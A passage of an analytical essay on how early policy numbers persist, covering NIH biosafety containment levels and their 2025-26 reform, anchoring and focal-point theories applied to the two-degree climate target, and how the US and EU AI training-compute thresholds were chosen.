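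In April 1981 the committee considered a proposal from Allan Campbell and David Baltimore to go further and turn the rules into a voluntary code with no penalties. Baltimore had helped write the 1974 letter that called for the pause. A working group rejected the idea, but that December the committee published a voluntary code based on a revised proposal from Baltimore. Three days later NIH published an alternative by Susan Gottesman, who had chaired the working group. Her version kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required advance review of certain experiments. In February 1982 the committee voted for it by 17 to 3.

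### Did the rules change faster than the evidence?

The order of events supports the critics. The first general relaxation took effect two months before the polyoma results were published. NIH proposed a programme to assess the risks of recombinant DNA in April 1979 but did not adopt it until September. Rowe sat on the NIH committee, so its members may have known his early results, but outsiders commenting on the revision could not check them.

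Critics also disputed what the results meant. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in 1979 that defenders of the research were passing over the positive findings. The lambda experiments had shown that a bacterial virus could carry an animal virus into a mouse, a route of infection unknown in nature.

In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that the expert meetings concentrated on epidemics, the hazard that was easiest to dismiss, and neglected harm to laboratory workers. She also thought that scientific and commercial competition did much to explain why governments relaxed the rules when they did. Cassata and de Chadarevian partly support this. They find that EMBO, which was worried about Europe's competitive position, influenced both the American rules and their "subsequent dismantling".

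Later experience favours the people who relaxed the rules. Talbot could write in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones over ten years without a demonstrated hazard. When *n* independent trials produce no harm, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the chance of harm is about

3 ÷ *n*

so a million harmless clones would put the chance at no more than about three in a million per clone. This only works if somebody would have noticed the harm. An outbreak of poisoning would have been hard to miss, but nobody was following laboratory workers closely enough to detect a slightly higher rate of cancer twenty years later. The record is very good evidence against common, acute harm and much weaker evidence against rare or slow harm.

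The critics were therefore right about the timing, but as far as anyone can tell they overestimated the danger. NIH could have waited until 1980 without much harm to safety or to the case for relaxing the rules, though biologists would have worked another year under restrictions that most of them considered pointless.

### What remains of the 1976 scheme

The four levels remained in use after the original assignments of experiments to them were relaxed. In 1984 CDC and NIH published *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual for work with known germs. Its text, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Biosafety In The Laboratory* (1989), describes biosafety levels 1 to 4 as parallel to P1 to P4 and consistent with CDC's older classes of disease agents. The manual puts hepatitis B virus at level 2, the tuberculosis bacterium at level 3 and Lassa fever virus at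 level 4. Doctors had observed the effects of these agents in patients, so the levels had a firmer basis here than for mouse DNA.

The lowest level also became stricter, since the 1984 manual prohibits eating and mouth pipetting even at level 1.

Laboratories around the world now use a four-level scale, though not all of them took it from the American manual. The World Health Organization (WHO) published its own manual in 1983, with four risk groups for germs, and European law also adopted four classes. WHO moved away from fixed levels in its 2020 edition and now recommends a core set of precautions for all laboratories, with stronger ones where a local risk assessment shows they are needed.

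Three numbers from 1976 remain in the NIH Guidelines:

| 1976 number | Present use |
|---|---|
| Four levels of physical containment | Still four, as BL1 to BL4 |
| Ten litres of culture | Separate containment rules apply above this volume, and K-12 work loses its exemption |
| Survival of no more than one in 10^8 | Still the standard for the middle grade of biological containment |

The ten-litre figure was originally a trigger for review by the NIH committee. In the 2002 edition, *Appendix G. Physical Containment* instead directs anyone working with more than ten litres to a separate set of levels for large-scale work. A company can therefore grow thousands of litres of recombinant bacteria if it has suitable equipment. The guidelines no longer include the table that ranked animals by their closeness to humans or the rule that allowed a lower containment level for DNA that was 99 percent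 pure.

### Evidence for the levels today

Engineers can measure how well a safety cabinet or an air filter works. Estimating how many infections each level prevents is much harder, because that requires knowing the number of infections and the amount of work done at each level. The 1984 manual cites surveys that had collected 3,921 laboratory infections by 1976, fewer than 20 percent of them linked to a known accident, but says that actual rates of infection are "typically not available".

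The few rates it could cite came from comparisons with the general population. Staff in Danish clinical laboratories had seven times the usual incidence of hepatitis, and English medical laboratory workers had five times the usual risk of tuberculosis. These figures show that the work was dangerous, but not whether level 3 is safer than level 2 for the same germ, or by how much.

Later reviews also lack figures for how many people did the work. In 2024 Stuart Blacksell and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Microbe* that they had found published accounts of 309 laboratory infections between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes of pathogens. Half of the infections involved one common type of salmonella, which laboratories normally handle at level 2. Without knowing how many people handled it, no one can tell whether level 2 is too lenient or whether there were many infections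 simply because so many students and technicians work with salmonella.

The 1984 manual concluded that laboratories had not proved to be a threat to the surrounding community. It noted that CDC had recorded 109 infections among its own workers from 1947 to 1973, none of which spread to family or other contacts. That conclusion now needs qualifying, because in 2004 researchers at a Beijing institute caught SARS and the outbreak reached nine people, one of whom died.

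Public health laboratories that NIH consulted about new rules urged it to base oversight on the incident reports it already receives, according to a summary by NIH (2026). The reports would help identify which procedures go wrong. To compare containment levels, NIH would also need to know how often people carry out those procedures safely.

### Reform in 2025 and 2026

Two reforms are under way in the United States. President Trump began the first in May 2025 with Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. It mainly concerns "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which could make a germ more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment. The order called for a new policy within 120 days, but the White House did not release it until 28 July 2026.

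The policy bans federal funding for such research and replaces earlier rules that relied on a limited list of pathogens (Cobb 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Institutions must now judge the possible consequences of all their life sciences research, whatever organism it involves. Those that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

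A list is easy to apply but misses any danger not on it. A test based on consequences can cover new dangers, but it requires scientists to predict what an experiment will produce, which was the difficulty in 1976. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording leaves unclear which studies the government will fund. Like the original Guidelines, the policy cannot stop all such research. That would require "additional statutory action", according to a passage of the policy quoted by Jones Day (2026).

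The second reform would replace the NIH Guidelines themselves. NIH began a review in September 2025 and published a draft policy on 19 August 2026 in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). The main differences, from a comparison by NIH (2026), are these:

| | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | Human health hazards in biomedical laboratories, including natural germs and toxins; modified plants no longer covered |
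| Lowering a containment level | Requires NIH approval | Local committee decides for moderate-risk germs; NIH decides first requests for the two most dangerous groups |
| Low-risk projects | No delegated review | One committee member may approve certain kinds |
| Incident reports | Public can obtain them through freedom of information requests | Institutions must post all of them online |

The wider scope would change practice less than it seems, because most local committees already review other dangerous biological work, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Publishing every incident could matter more, because it would give researchers their first broad public record of what goes wrong at each containment level.

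The draft would still bind institutions through their funding. An institution with any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its covered research, including projects that someone else pays for, but the policy would not cover a company with no NIH money.

NIH also asked whether risk groups, its four classes of germs ranked by danger, are still a useful starting point, particularly for germs that scientists have modified. It suggested using the biosafety levels in the current edition of the 1984 manual instead, so it was asking how to assign work to the four levels, not whether to keep them.

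NIH (2026) planned to publish the final policy in the autumn of 2026, after comments closed on 19 October. Under the draft, the policy would take effect six months after publication, so the current Guidelines would stay in force until at least late April 2027.

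## Why an early number keeps its place

Laboratories have sorted their work into four containment levels for fifty years, and governments have used two degrees as a climate limit for thirty, although nobody gave a strong reason for choosing either number over nearby ones. One explanation is psychological: people's estimates move towards any figure they have already heard. A number may also last because it helps people agree, because different groups can use it in their own ways, or because replacing it would take too much money or effort. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same number, but they predict different things, so a case that fits one may count against another.

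### The wheel of fortune and the dice

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel gave 10 and 45 percent when it gave 65, a shift of about 36 percent of the difference between the two wheel numbers. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

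A person's own unfinished calculation can also be an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. Students who saw the same numbers in ascending order, starting with 1 × 2 × 3, gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and then guessed upwards, but not nearly far enough. Experts who refine a rough first calculation may also adjust it too little.

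Judges and lawyers are susceptible too. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich 2006) describes two experiments that Englich ran with Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack. In the first, judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read about a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, with a note that the number was random. Those who saw the higher number gave longer sentences. In the second experiment, junior lawyers set the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give three or nine. Of the lawyers, 79 percent said that the number was irrelevant to their decision, but it still affected their sentences.

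Daniel Kahneman made the dice experiment famous. In his retelling, which Quotewise reproduces in part, judges with more than fifteen years on the bench roll the dice, and their sentences average about five months after a three and about eight months after a nine. He seems to have combined two studies. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an earlier experiment in which the judges had fifteen years' experience. A computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded either 12 or 34 months, and the judges' sentences differed by almost eight months depending on the demand. That is about 36 percent of the gap between the demands, the same share as in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment.

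Two other findings from legal research are closer to the history of policy thresholds. Englich reports that defence lawyers also move their recommendations towards the prosecutor's demand, apparently without noticing. Someone who opposes a number can therefore help to keep the debate near it. The second finding is that a legal cap on damages can raise the amounts courts award. Similarly, governments started to treat WBGU's generous upper limit on warming as a target.

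### How strong is the effect?

Anchoring has replicated better than many findings in psychology. In the Many Labs project of 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people and found large effects. But their anchors were not random. The researchers told some participants that Mount Everest was higher than 2,000 feet and others that it was lower than 45,500 feet, which participants could reasonably take as a hint.

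Results are weaker when people put a price on something. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of what people would pay for goods or accept in exchange for them. The early studies found strong and consistent anchoring, and later ones found less. For legal decisions, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues found somewhat smaller effects in criminal cases than in civil ones, according to the extracts in Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*. They also found that a defendant who replies with a low figure does little to weaken the effect of the first figure. The experiments with judges and dice each used only a few dozen people and a case on paper, so their estimates of the effect sizes are rough.

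Psychologists still disagree about how anchoring works. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence of such one-directional adjustment. Another theory is that comparing a case with a number brings to mind facts that fit the number. For example, a judge who asks whether nine months is too little will think of what makes the theft serious.

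People may also treat a number as information because they assume that whoever mentioned it had a reason. The dice experiment shows that this isn't the whole explanation, but this effect matters a great deal outside the laboratory. A minister who gives weight to two degrees because a scientific council proposed it is behaving sensibly, but may be wrong to assume that the council had good reasons for the exact value as well as for having a limit.

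### Committees and legislatures

A committee can correct its members' errors if they err in different directions. When all of them have heard the same number, they are likely to err in the same direction, and averaging their estimates does not remove the error. Glen Whyte and James Sebenius found in 1997 that small groups were about as susceptible to anchors as individuals.

Legislatures should be better able than these groups to resist an early number, because they have months instead of minutes, staff who can check a derivation, and opponents with a reason to attack it. Courts have their own safeguards, and Engel (2022), in *Judicial Decision-Making*, asks how far these change what judges do. The experiments on individuals can't show how far a parliament's safeguards change its decisions. They also measure an effect minutes after people hear a number, whereas the two-degree target has lasted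 for decades.

Anchoring also doesn't explain why the EU, the G8 and the major economies all chose exactly two degrees. It pulls people only part of the way towards a figure. If the pull were as strong as in the wheel experiment, a minister who would otherwise have chosen three degrees would choose about 2.6 after hearing "two", and ministers with other preferences would choose other numbers near two. Anchoring may help to explain why the rival proposals at Copenhagen were as close to two as 1 and 1.5 degrees, though the countries behind them had their own reasons.

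### Focal points

Copying a number exactly makes sense when people want to choose whatever the others choose. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such choices in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate beforehand. Nearly all chose noon, and a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. The booth was a focal point, an option people choose because each expects the others to choose it.

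Jaeger and Jaeger defend two degrees on these grounds. They compare it mainly to the 50 km/h speed limit in European cities. A limit of 47 or 53 would work about as well, but 50 is easier to agree on. A limit of 10 would make driving pointless and 100 would be too dangerous. A city can choose a prominent number between those extremes without calculating the exact bounds, and change it if experience shows a need. By the same reasoning, governments could adopt two degrees without proving that it was the best limit. Jaeger and Jaeger thought it a much better focal point than 1.5 degrees, a concentration in parts per million, or a temperature limit combined with a limit on the rate of warming.

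This is a good argument for having some simple number. It is a weaker argument for two degrees, because which numbers look simple depends on the units. Britain's speed limit of 30 miles an hour is about 48 km/h, and it matters little whether a city chooses 48 or 50. The difference matters more for a climate target. Jaeger and Jaeger accept that "3 or 2° Fahrenheit might have worked" as well. Three degrees Fahrenheit is 1.7 degrees Celsius, and at the IPCC's central estimate of warming per tonne, the difference from two degrees Celsius is worth about 740 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or more than 17 years of present emissions.

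They would probably reply that the world gained more from having a goal in 2010 than it lost by choosing a slightly wrong one. They may be right, but they expected governments to revise the number after decades of experience with climate policy. The Paris Agreement added 1.5 degrees only five years later, mainly because vulnerable countries demanded it. Focal-point theory did not predict this, and it is much easier to identify the prominent number after people have converged on it.

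The argument also depends on the climate problem being a coordination game, in which nobody gains by departing from what the others do, just as a driver in Paris gains nothing by driving on the left. Cutting emissions looks different, because one country pays for the cut and every country benefits, so each would prefer the others to do it. Jaeger and Jaeger answer that an economy can have several stable states, including prosperous ones with low emissions, and that some countries could move to such a state even if their competitors did not. They cite a theorem that standard models of a market economy can have any number of equilibria, but it does not show that any of those equilibria has low emissions or that a country could get there cheaply.

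### The threshold game

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested when a threshold leads people to cooperate. They put students in Germany into groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every contributed chip earned each group member €0.05, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

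Suppose that everyone contributes 15 chips, so that the group has exactly 150. Each player pays

(10 × €0.10) + (5 × €1) = €6

A player who holds back one chip saves €1 but loses €15.05, of which €15 comes from the group missing the threshold and €0.05 from there being one chip fewer to pay out. Nobody who expects the others to contribute their share will want to hold back. But if everyone expects the others to contribute nothing, contributing nothing is also stable, since no player can reach 150 alone. The players therefore have to coordinate, and they can use 150 as their shared target.

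In another version, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and the players did not know where. Within that range, each extra chip lowered the chance of losing €15 by about one percentage point. To the player who bought it, the chip was worth

€0.05 + (0.01 × €15) = €0.20

Above 100 chips, an extra chip was worth €0.20 to each of the ten players, or €2 to the whole group. An expensive chip cost €1, so buying one benefited the group but lost the buyer money. Below 100 chips, an extra one did nothing to prevent the loss, so even a cheap chip cost its buyer more than it returned. With the threshold uncertain, the players again faced a free-rider problem, because the group would do best by contributing all 200 chips but each player would do better by contributing less.

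The students behaved much as one would expect from this arithmetic. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. When the threshold was uncertain, contributions collapsed and the groups nearly always suffered the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which in one version could be anything from €10 to €20, made little difference. In a follow-up published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible thresholds, and groups often cooperated once the range was small enough.

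In the game, a group that fell one chip short of the threshold lost €15 per person, as the experimenters had promised. Nothing comparable happens at 2.01 degrees of warming, because agreeing on a target does not create a sudden loss just beyond it. The result therefore doesn't show that a firm number like two degrees will make countries cooperate. The real danger points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, are uncertain, which puts countries closer to the version of the game in which cooperation failed. Barrett and Dannenberg thought their result could explain why countries agree on a collective goal and then act as if they were blind to the risk.

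The game is also much simpler than a treaty. Ten students with equal endowments made one decision about small sums, while nearly 200 governments with very different emissions and wealth negotiate repeatedly and answer to voters. Repetition might make cooperation easier, because a country can respond when another falls short, but inequality probably makes it harder. The experiment is useful mainly because it separates agreeing on a number from acting on it. Coordination can explain why two degrees keeps appearing in declarations even while pledges fall short of it.

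The containment rules are an easier case of coordination. Once European rules matched the American ones, neither side had much reason to hold back its own biologists with stricter rules.

### Boundary objects

People can use the same number for different purposes. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" in 1989, in a study of the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Amateur collectors, trappers, university administrators and professional zoologists helped build the museum's collection for different reasons. They could work together because they shared boundary objects such as specimens, standard forms and maps of California, which were precise enough for everyone to recognise but flexible enough for each group to use in its own way.

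Cointe and colleagues think that researchers studying damage could use two degrees as a danger level, while those studying energy could use it to compare emission paths. The target also connected two subjects of negotiation, cutting emissions and coping with their effects, because emissions cause those effects by raising the temperature. They also think its vagueness was useful. Scientists can say fairly precisely when the air will contain 450 ppm of greenhouse gases, but much less precisely when the world will have warmed by two degrees.

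They compare it with climate sensitivity, the subject of *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy*, a 1998 paper by Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues. In 1979 a panel of American scientists under Jule Charney put the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. The IPCC still used that range in the mid-1990s, although climate models had changed a great deal. According to a 2004 article in *Science* by Richard Kerr, one leading model gave about two degrees and another about four, and Charney widened the range by half a degree at each end. In 1995 WBGU also widened its range of past temperatures by half a degree at each end.

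Van der Sluijs and colleagues argue that scientists kept the range by changing what it stood for. At different times it could mean the spread of model results or a judgement about where the true value probably lay, and nobody assigned it a probability. The best guess moved from 3 to 2.5 degrees while the range stayed the same. Modellers could keep disagreeing about clouds, and officials could keep planning, without reopening the whole question each time a new model appeared. The "anchoring" in the title refers to how the range steadied the debate, rather than to the bias that Tversky and Kahneman found in individual judgement.

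If this explanation is right, a number should stay the same while its meaning changes, and some clearly have. Negotiators kept two degrees while the concentration they paired with it fell from 550 to 450 ppm, and NIH kept its ten-litre figure but changed it from a trigger for committee review into the boundary between two sets of rules. But almost any concept is somewhat vague, so a researcher who starts from a number that lasted can always find some vagueness in it. The explanation would be more convincing if vague numbers lasted longer than precise ones in a sample chosen beforehand.

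### The cost of replacing a number

The fourth explanation is that once people have built equipment, records or rules around a number, changing it has drawbacks, even if a different number would have been better at the start. This explanation involves no psychology and very little politics. In climate research, for example, Jaeger and Jaeger note that the great majority of modellers followed Nordhaus in using doubled carbon dioxide as their standard case. A modeller could study a 70 percent increase instead, but would lose the comparison with everyone else's results.

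This explanation also predicts the direction of change, because moving one way usually costs more than moving the other. A laboratory with P3 ventilation can do P2 work without spending anything, but moving an experiment from P2 to P3 could mean installing new ventilation. Scientists therefore had good reason to welcome lower assignments and resist higher ones, and NIH mostly lowered them. The number of levels stayed at four. Changing it would have meant reclassifying the rooms in every laboratory and the germs in every manual, with no obvious gain to anyone.

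This explanation fits the laboratory levels better than the two-degree target. Nobody had bought equipment that would work only with a two-degree target. The main risk in changing it was diplomatic, since a government that reopens one settled point invites others to reopen theirs. In Paris, governments avoided much of this risk by adding 1.5 degrees beside the older figure instead of replacing it.

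The difficulty of changing a number does not prove that a better one was available. Economists have argued about this since 1985, when Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard as an example of an inferior standard that lasted because typists had already learned it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for a faster keyboard was poor. If they are right, QWERTY lasted partly because it was good enough.

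### Numbers that faded

All four explanations have a common problem. If a researcher looks only at numbers that lasted, any feature they have in common will seem to explain their survival, even if numbers that disappeared had it too. This mistake is known as survivorship bias. A fairer test includes the early numbers that faded:

| Early number | Basis for the value | Later history |
|---|---|---|
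| Warming of 2 °C | Past climates plus a half-degree margin | In the Paris Agreement |
| 550 ppm of carbon dioxide | Roughly double the pre-industrial level | Displaced by 450 ppm before 2009 |
| Warming of 0.2 °C a decade | Damage estimates and an "educated guess" | Never became a shared goal |
| Climate sensitivity of 1.5 to 4.5 °C | Two models plus a half-degree margin | Largely unchanged until 2021 |
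| Four containment levels | Similar to existing classes of germs | Still in use |
| DNA at least 99 percent pure | Within reach of standard methods | Gone from the NIH Guidelines |
| Survival of one cell in 10^8 | No published reason | Still in use |

The quality of the derivation does not explain why some early numbers lasted and others did not. WBGU explained its limit on the rate of warming at greater length than the margin in its temperature limit. Being first does not explain it either. Nordhaus used a doubling of carbon dioxide as the limit in his model and mentioned two degrees only on the way to it. Politicians and modellers then repeated 550 ppm for years. If early exposure were enough, 550 ppm should have lasted at least as well as two degrees. Simplicity explains little, since "double" is as simple as "two" and the 0.2 in the rate limit is as round as 2.

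A more promising difference is that 550 ppm was a means of limiting warming to two degrees. When it became clear that this concentration would probably lead to more warming than that, governments could not sensibly keep both numbers, and they kept two degrees. Similarly, NIH revised the levels for particular experiments as its view of the risk changed, but expressed each revision on the same four-level scale. Numbers seem more likely to last when people use them to set other numbers.

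WBGU's limit on the rate of warming had a political disadvantage. The world was already warming by nearly 0.2 degrees a decade in the 1990s, so ministers who accepted the limit might have had to explain a breach while still in office. Those who agreed to the two-degree target in 1996 could expect to retire long before anyone could confirm that warming had exceeded it.

Two degrees also left countries more freedom than a concentration target did. The large emerging economies came to support it when they were caught between the EU's detailed proposals and the poorer countries' demand for 1.5 degrees. The timing supports this explanation. Cointe and colleagues counted uses of the terms and found that two degrees and the concentrations followed a similar path until around 2007 to 2008, when negotiations on long-term action began. Anchoring would have had an effect for years before that, so it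 can't easily explain why a gap opened when the bargaining started.

The survival standard of one in 10^8 does not fit this pattern. It is precise, a laboratory can test it within days, and NIH has had a procedure for changing it since 1978. It probably lasted because few people had a reason to challenge it. After NIH exempted most work with K-12 in 1981, the standard affected only a small part of the field.

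Seven cases are too few to settle much, especially when the features to compare were chosen after the outcomes were known. In a proper test, researchers would list every numerical limit in the policy documents of, say, 1990 to 1995. Raters who did not know what became of the limits would then score each one for precision, cost and delay before comparing the scores with the outcomes.

### Roughly right, or easily reinterpreted

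A number might last simply because it was about right. Climate sensitivity is the best example. In 2021 the IPCC combined evidence from past climates, the warming so far and the physics of clouds, and gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees with a best estimate of 3. Charney's panel had also chosen 3, and the new range lies inside the old one. The IPCC had raised the lower end to 2 degrees in 2007, but returned to 1.5 in 2013 when the evidence seemed to point lower. Van der Sluijs and colleagues may well be right that the fixed range was convenient, but the convenience did not preserve a false estimate. Being very wide also helped the range last, because a wide range is harder to prove wrong.

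Two degrees cannot be right in the same way, because it depends on how much harm people are willing to accept. Since governments adopted it, evidence about damage has mostly favoured a lower limit, while evidence about emissions has made even two degrees look hard to achieve. Cointe and colleagues observe that the target had come to look both too lax and too ambitious before Copenhagen, yet it remained in place. Critics on opposite sides can protect a number that neither likes if each prefers it to the other's proposal.

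The two-degree target was easy to reinterpret, which explains more of its history and also makes its persistence less impressive. A government that planned for 550 ppm in 1996 and one that planned for 450 ppm in 2009 could both say they were pursuing two degrees, although with a climate sensitivity of three degrees, the warming under their plans would differ by almost a degree.

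## How the first compute thresholds were chosen

The United States and the European Union chose their AI compute thresholds within six weeks of each other. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set a figure of 10^26 operations, on 30 October 2023, and EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 in talks that ended on 8 December. Neither published a calculation that leads to its number, whereas WBGU published its arithmetic for the two-degree target, including the half-degree margin. Tracing the origin of the AI figures therefore means piecing together early proposals, the legal texts and later statements.

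### Why the number had to come before the model

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed rules for general-purpose models that might be capable enough to threaten public safety. They worried that a developer might not discover a dangerous ability until after training, or even after release, and that nobody can recall a model once copies have spread. They therefore wanted rules that could cover development as well as release, so a company would need to know before training whether the rules applied.

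EU legislators also wanted developers to know in advance whether a model would cross the threshold. In a recital quoted in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, they noted that developers can know this before training ends.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, compared compute with the alternatives. These are some of Heim's first-pass ratings:

| Possible measure | How well it tracks risk | Known before training? |
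|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) | Medium to low | Yes |
| Amount of training data | Medium | Yes |
| Training compute | Medium to high | Yes |
| Capabilities | High | No, but before release |
| Effects on the public | Very high | No |

The ratings are Heim's own, and a critic of compute thresholds, which he favours, could rate compute lower. The last column is harder to dispute. Of the three measures known before training, Heim rates compute the best guide to risk. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives advance identification, however imperfect, as the main reason lawmakers use compute.

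### Estimating training compute

Compute reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data. The standard estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, which makes six.

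Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

By this estimate, the model passed the European threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through its training, and would have needed about 41 trillion to reach the American one. Meta could have calculated this before training began.

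The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic, including part of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* should count only the active ones. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that led the field in 2023, is reportedly one of these. OpenAI has never published its training compute, but leaked, unconfirmed figures of about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens give 2.2 × 10^25, close to the usual estimate of 2 × 10^25.

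Outsiders can also estimate compute from chip use. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100, a leading AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its peak rate, so 10^25 operations take at least 53,000 chip-weeks. Cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers, so a regulator could check a developer's figure against those records.

There was less agreement about which compute to count. Unlike the AI Act, Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent at the time, and that customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which would mean continually recalculating the total.

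### From an example to an executive order

The figure of 10^26 appears in an appendix to the July 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. They wrote that nobody had a rigorous way to tell in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous, and that "we do not have a definite recommendation". One option they listed was to treat any broadly trained model above some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous. Later they suggested exempting models below "(say)" 10^26 FLOP, so that small companies and academics would know the rules did not apply to them.

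They gave evidence that models trained with more compute tend to have broader and deeper capabilities, but no evidence that anything changes at 10^26 operations. They came closest to deriving the number when they remarked that no general model so far appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, which would favour a threshold above the existing models. They added in a footnote that 10^26 operations would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone. The drafters of the 1976 laboratory rules had also introduced their ten-litre limit with an "e.g.".

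Three and a half months later, President Biden put the figure in an executive order. He used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies tell the Commerce Department about models they were training or planning to train with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report safety test results and how they protected the models from theft. The order required the Commerce Department to define its own technical conditions and set 10^26 as the threshold until it did, without giving a reason for that value.

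Although the figures match, White House officials may not have taken theirs from the white paper. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites several proposals for a threshold above all deployed systems, some at 10^26 and others at 10^27. People who consider only powers of ten will often arrive at the same number independently. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, told ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* in late 2025 that he had arrived at the White House in 2021 already believing in "the centrality of computing power". His belief helps explain why the order uses compute, but not why it uses 10^26.

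The level of the order's threshold appears to be a numerical version of a standard in an earlier White House document. In July 2023 the administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. Most of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, and the document gave GPT-4 as one example of a released model. A company planning a new model could not be sure whether it would meet that description.

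### Biology and computing clusters

The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of genes and proteins. Officials feared that these models could help someone design a pathogen, and specialised models need far less compute than general ones. Again, they published no reason for the exact value.

At least one existing model already exceeded this threshold. xTrimoPGLM, a protein model released earlier in 2023, had 100 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens. By the standard formula, its training took 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the threshold.

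Heim and Koessler doubted whether a compute threshold made sense for biology. Researchers had done little work on how biological models improve with scale, and for the most specialised tools, data quality mattered much more than scale. These tools also needed about 100 times less compute than general models, so many laboratories could train one. Scaling 10^26 down by that ratio would have given officials a threshold of 10^24. They may have chosen a lower number to leave a wider margin because the possible harm was so great. Heim also pointed out that a developer could easily get around the word "primarily" by adding enough non-biological data to make the biological data a minority.

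The order's third figure, 10^20 operations per second, measures the speed of a computing cluster rather than the total work of training. Companies had to report any cluster in a single data centre that could reach it. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real training runs at perhaps 40 percent of a cluster's full speed, so a cluster at the order's threshold would take 29 days to train a model at the 10^26-operation threshold. A cluster ten times slower would need nearly ten months, longer than most developers spend on a training run, and one ten times faster would need about three days. The cluster threshold therefore makes sense as a way to find facilities that could train such a model in a reasonable time. It is the best-supported number in the order, although the reasoning behind it has to be reconstructed and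 depends on the 10^26 figure.

ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* mistakenly described the main threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which would be a million times the speed of the clusters that companies had to report.

### The European figure

The European number came out of a dispute over whether to regulate general-purpose models. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for all developers of foundation models, the large models that others adapt for many uses. During the autumn, negotiators discussed a stricter tier for the most powerful ones. France, Germany and Italy objected in November and asked for codes of conduct instead, partly because they feared the rules would hurt European developers such as the French company Mistral. The compromise kept light duties for all general-purpose models and added heavier ones for models with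 systemic risk. To identify these models, negotiators agreed in the final talks in December on a threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute.

They met in private, and there is no public record of what other values they considered or why they rejected them. In questions and answers published later that month, the Commission justified the threshold by saying that it captured the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough.

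The text of the AI Act supports this explanation. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler read this to mean whichever models are most advanced at the time, with 10^25 as an approximation that the Commission would have to update. On that reading, legislators had a rule for choosing the number, but the rule identifies the leading models and doesn't establish that they are dangerous.

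### Did existing models determine both numbers?

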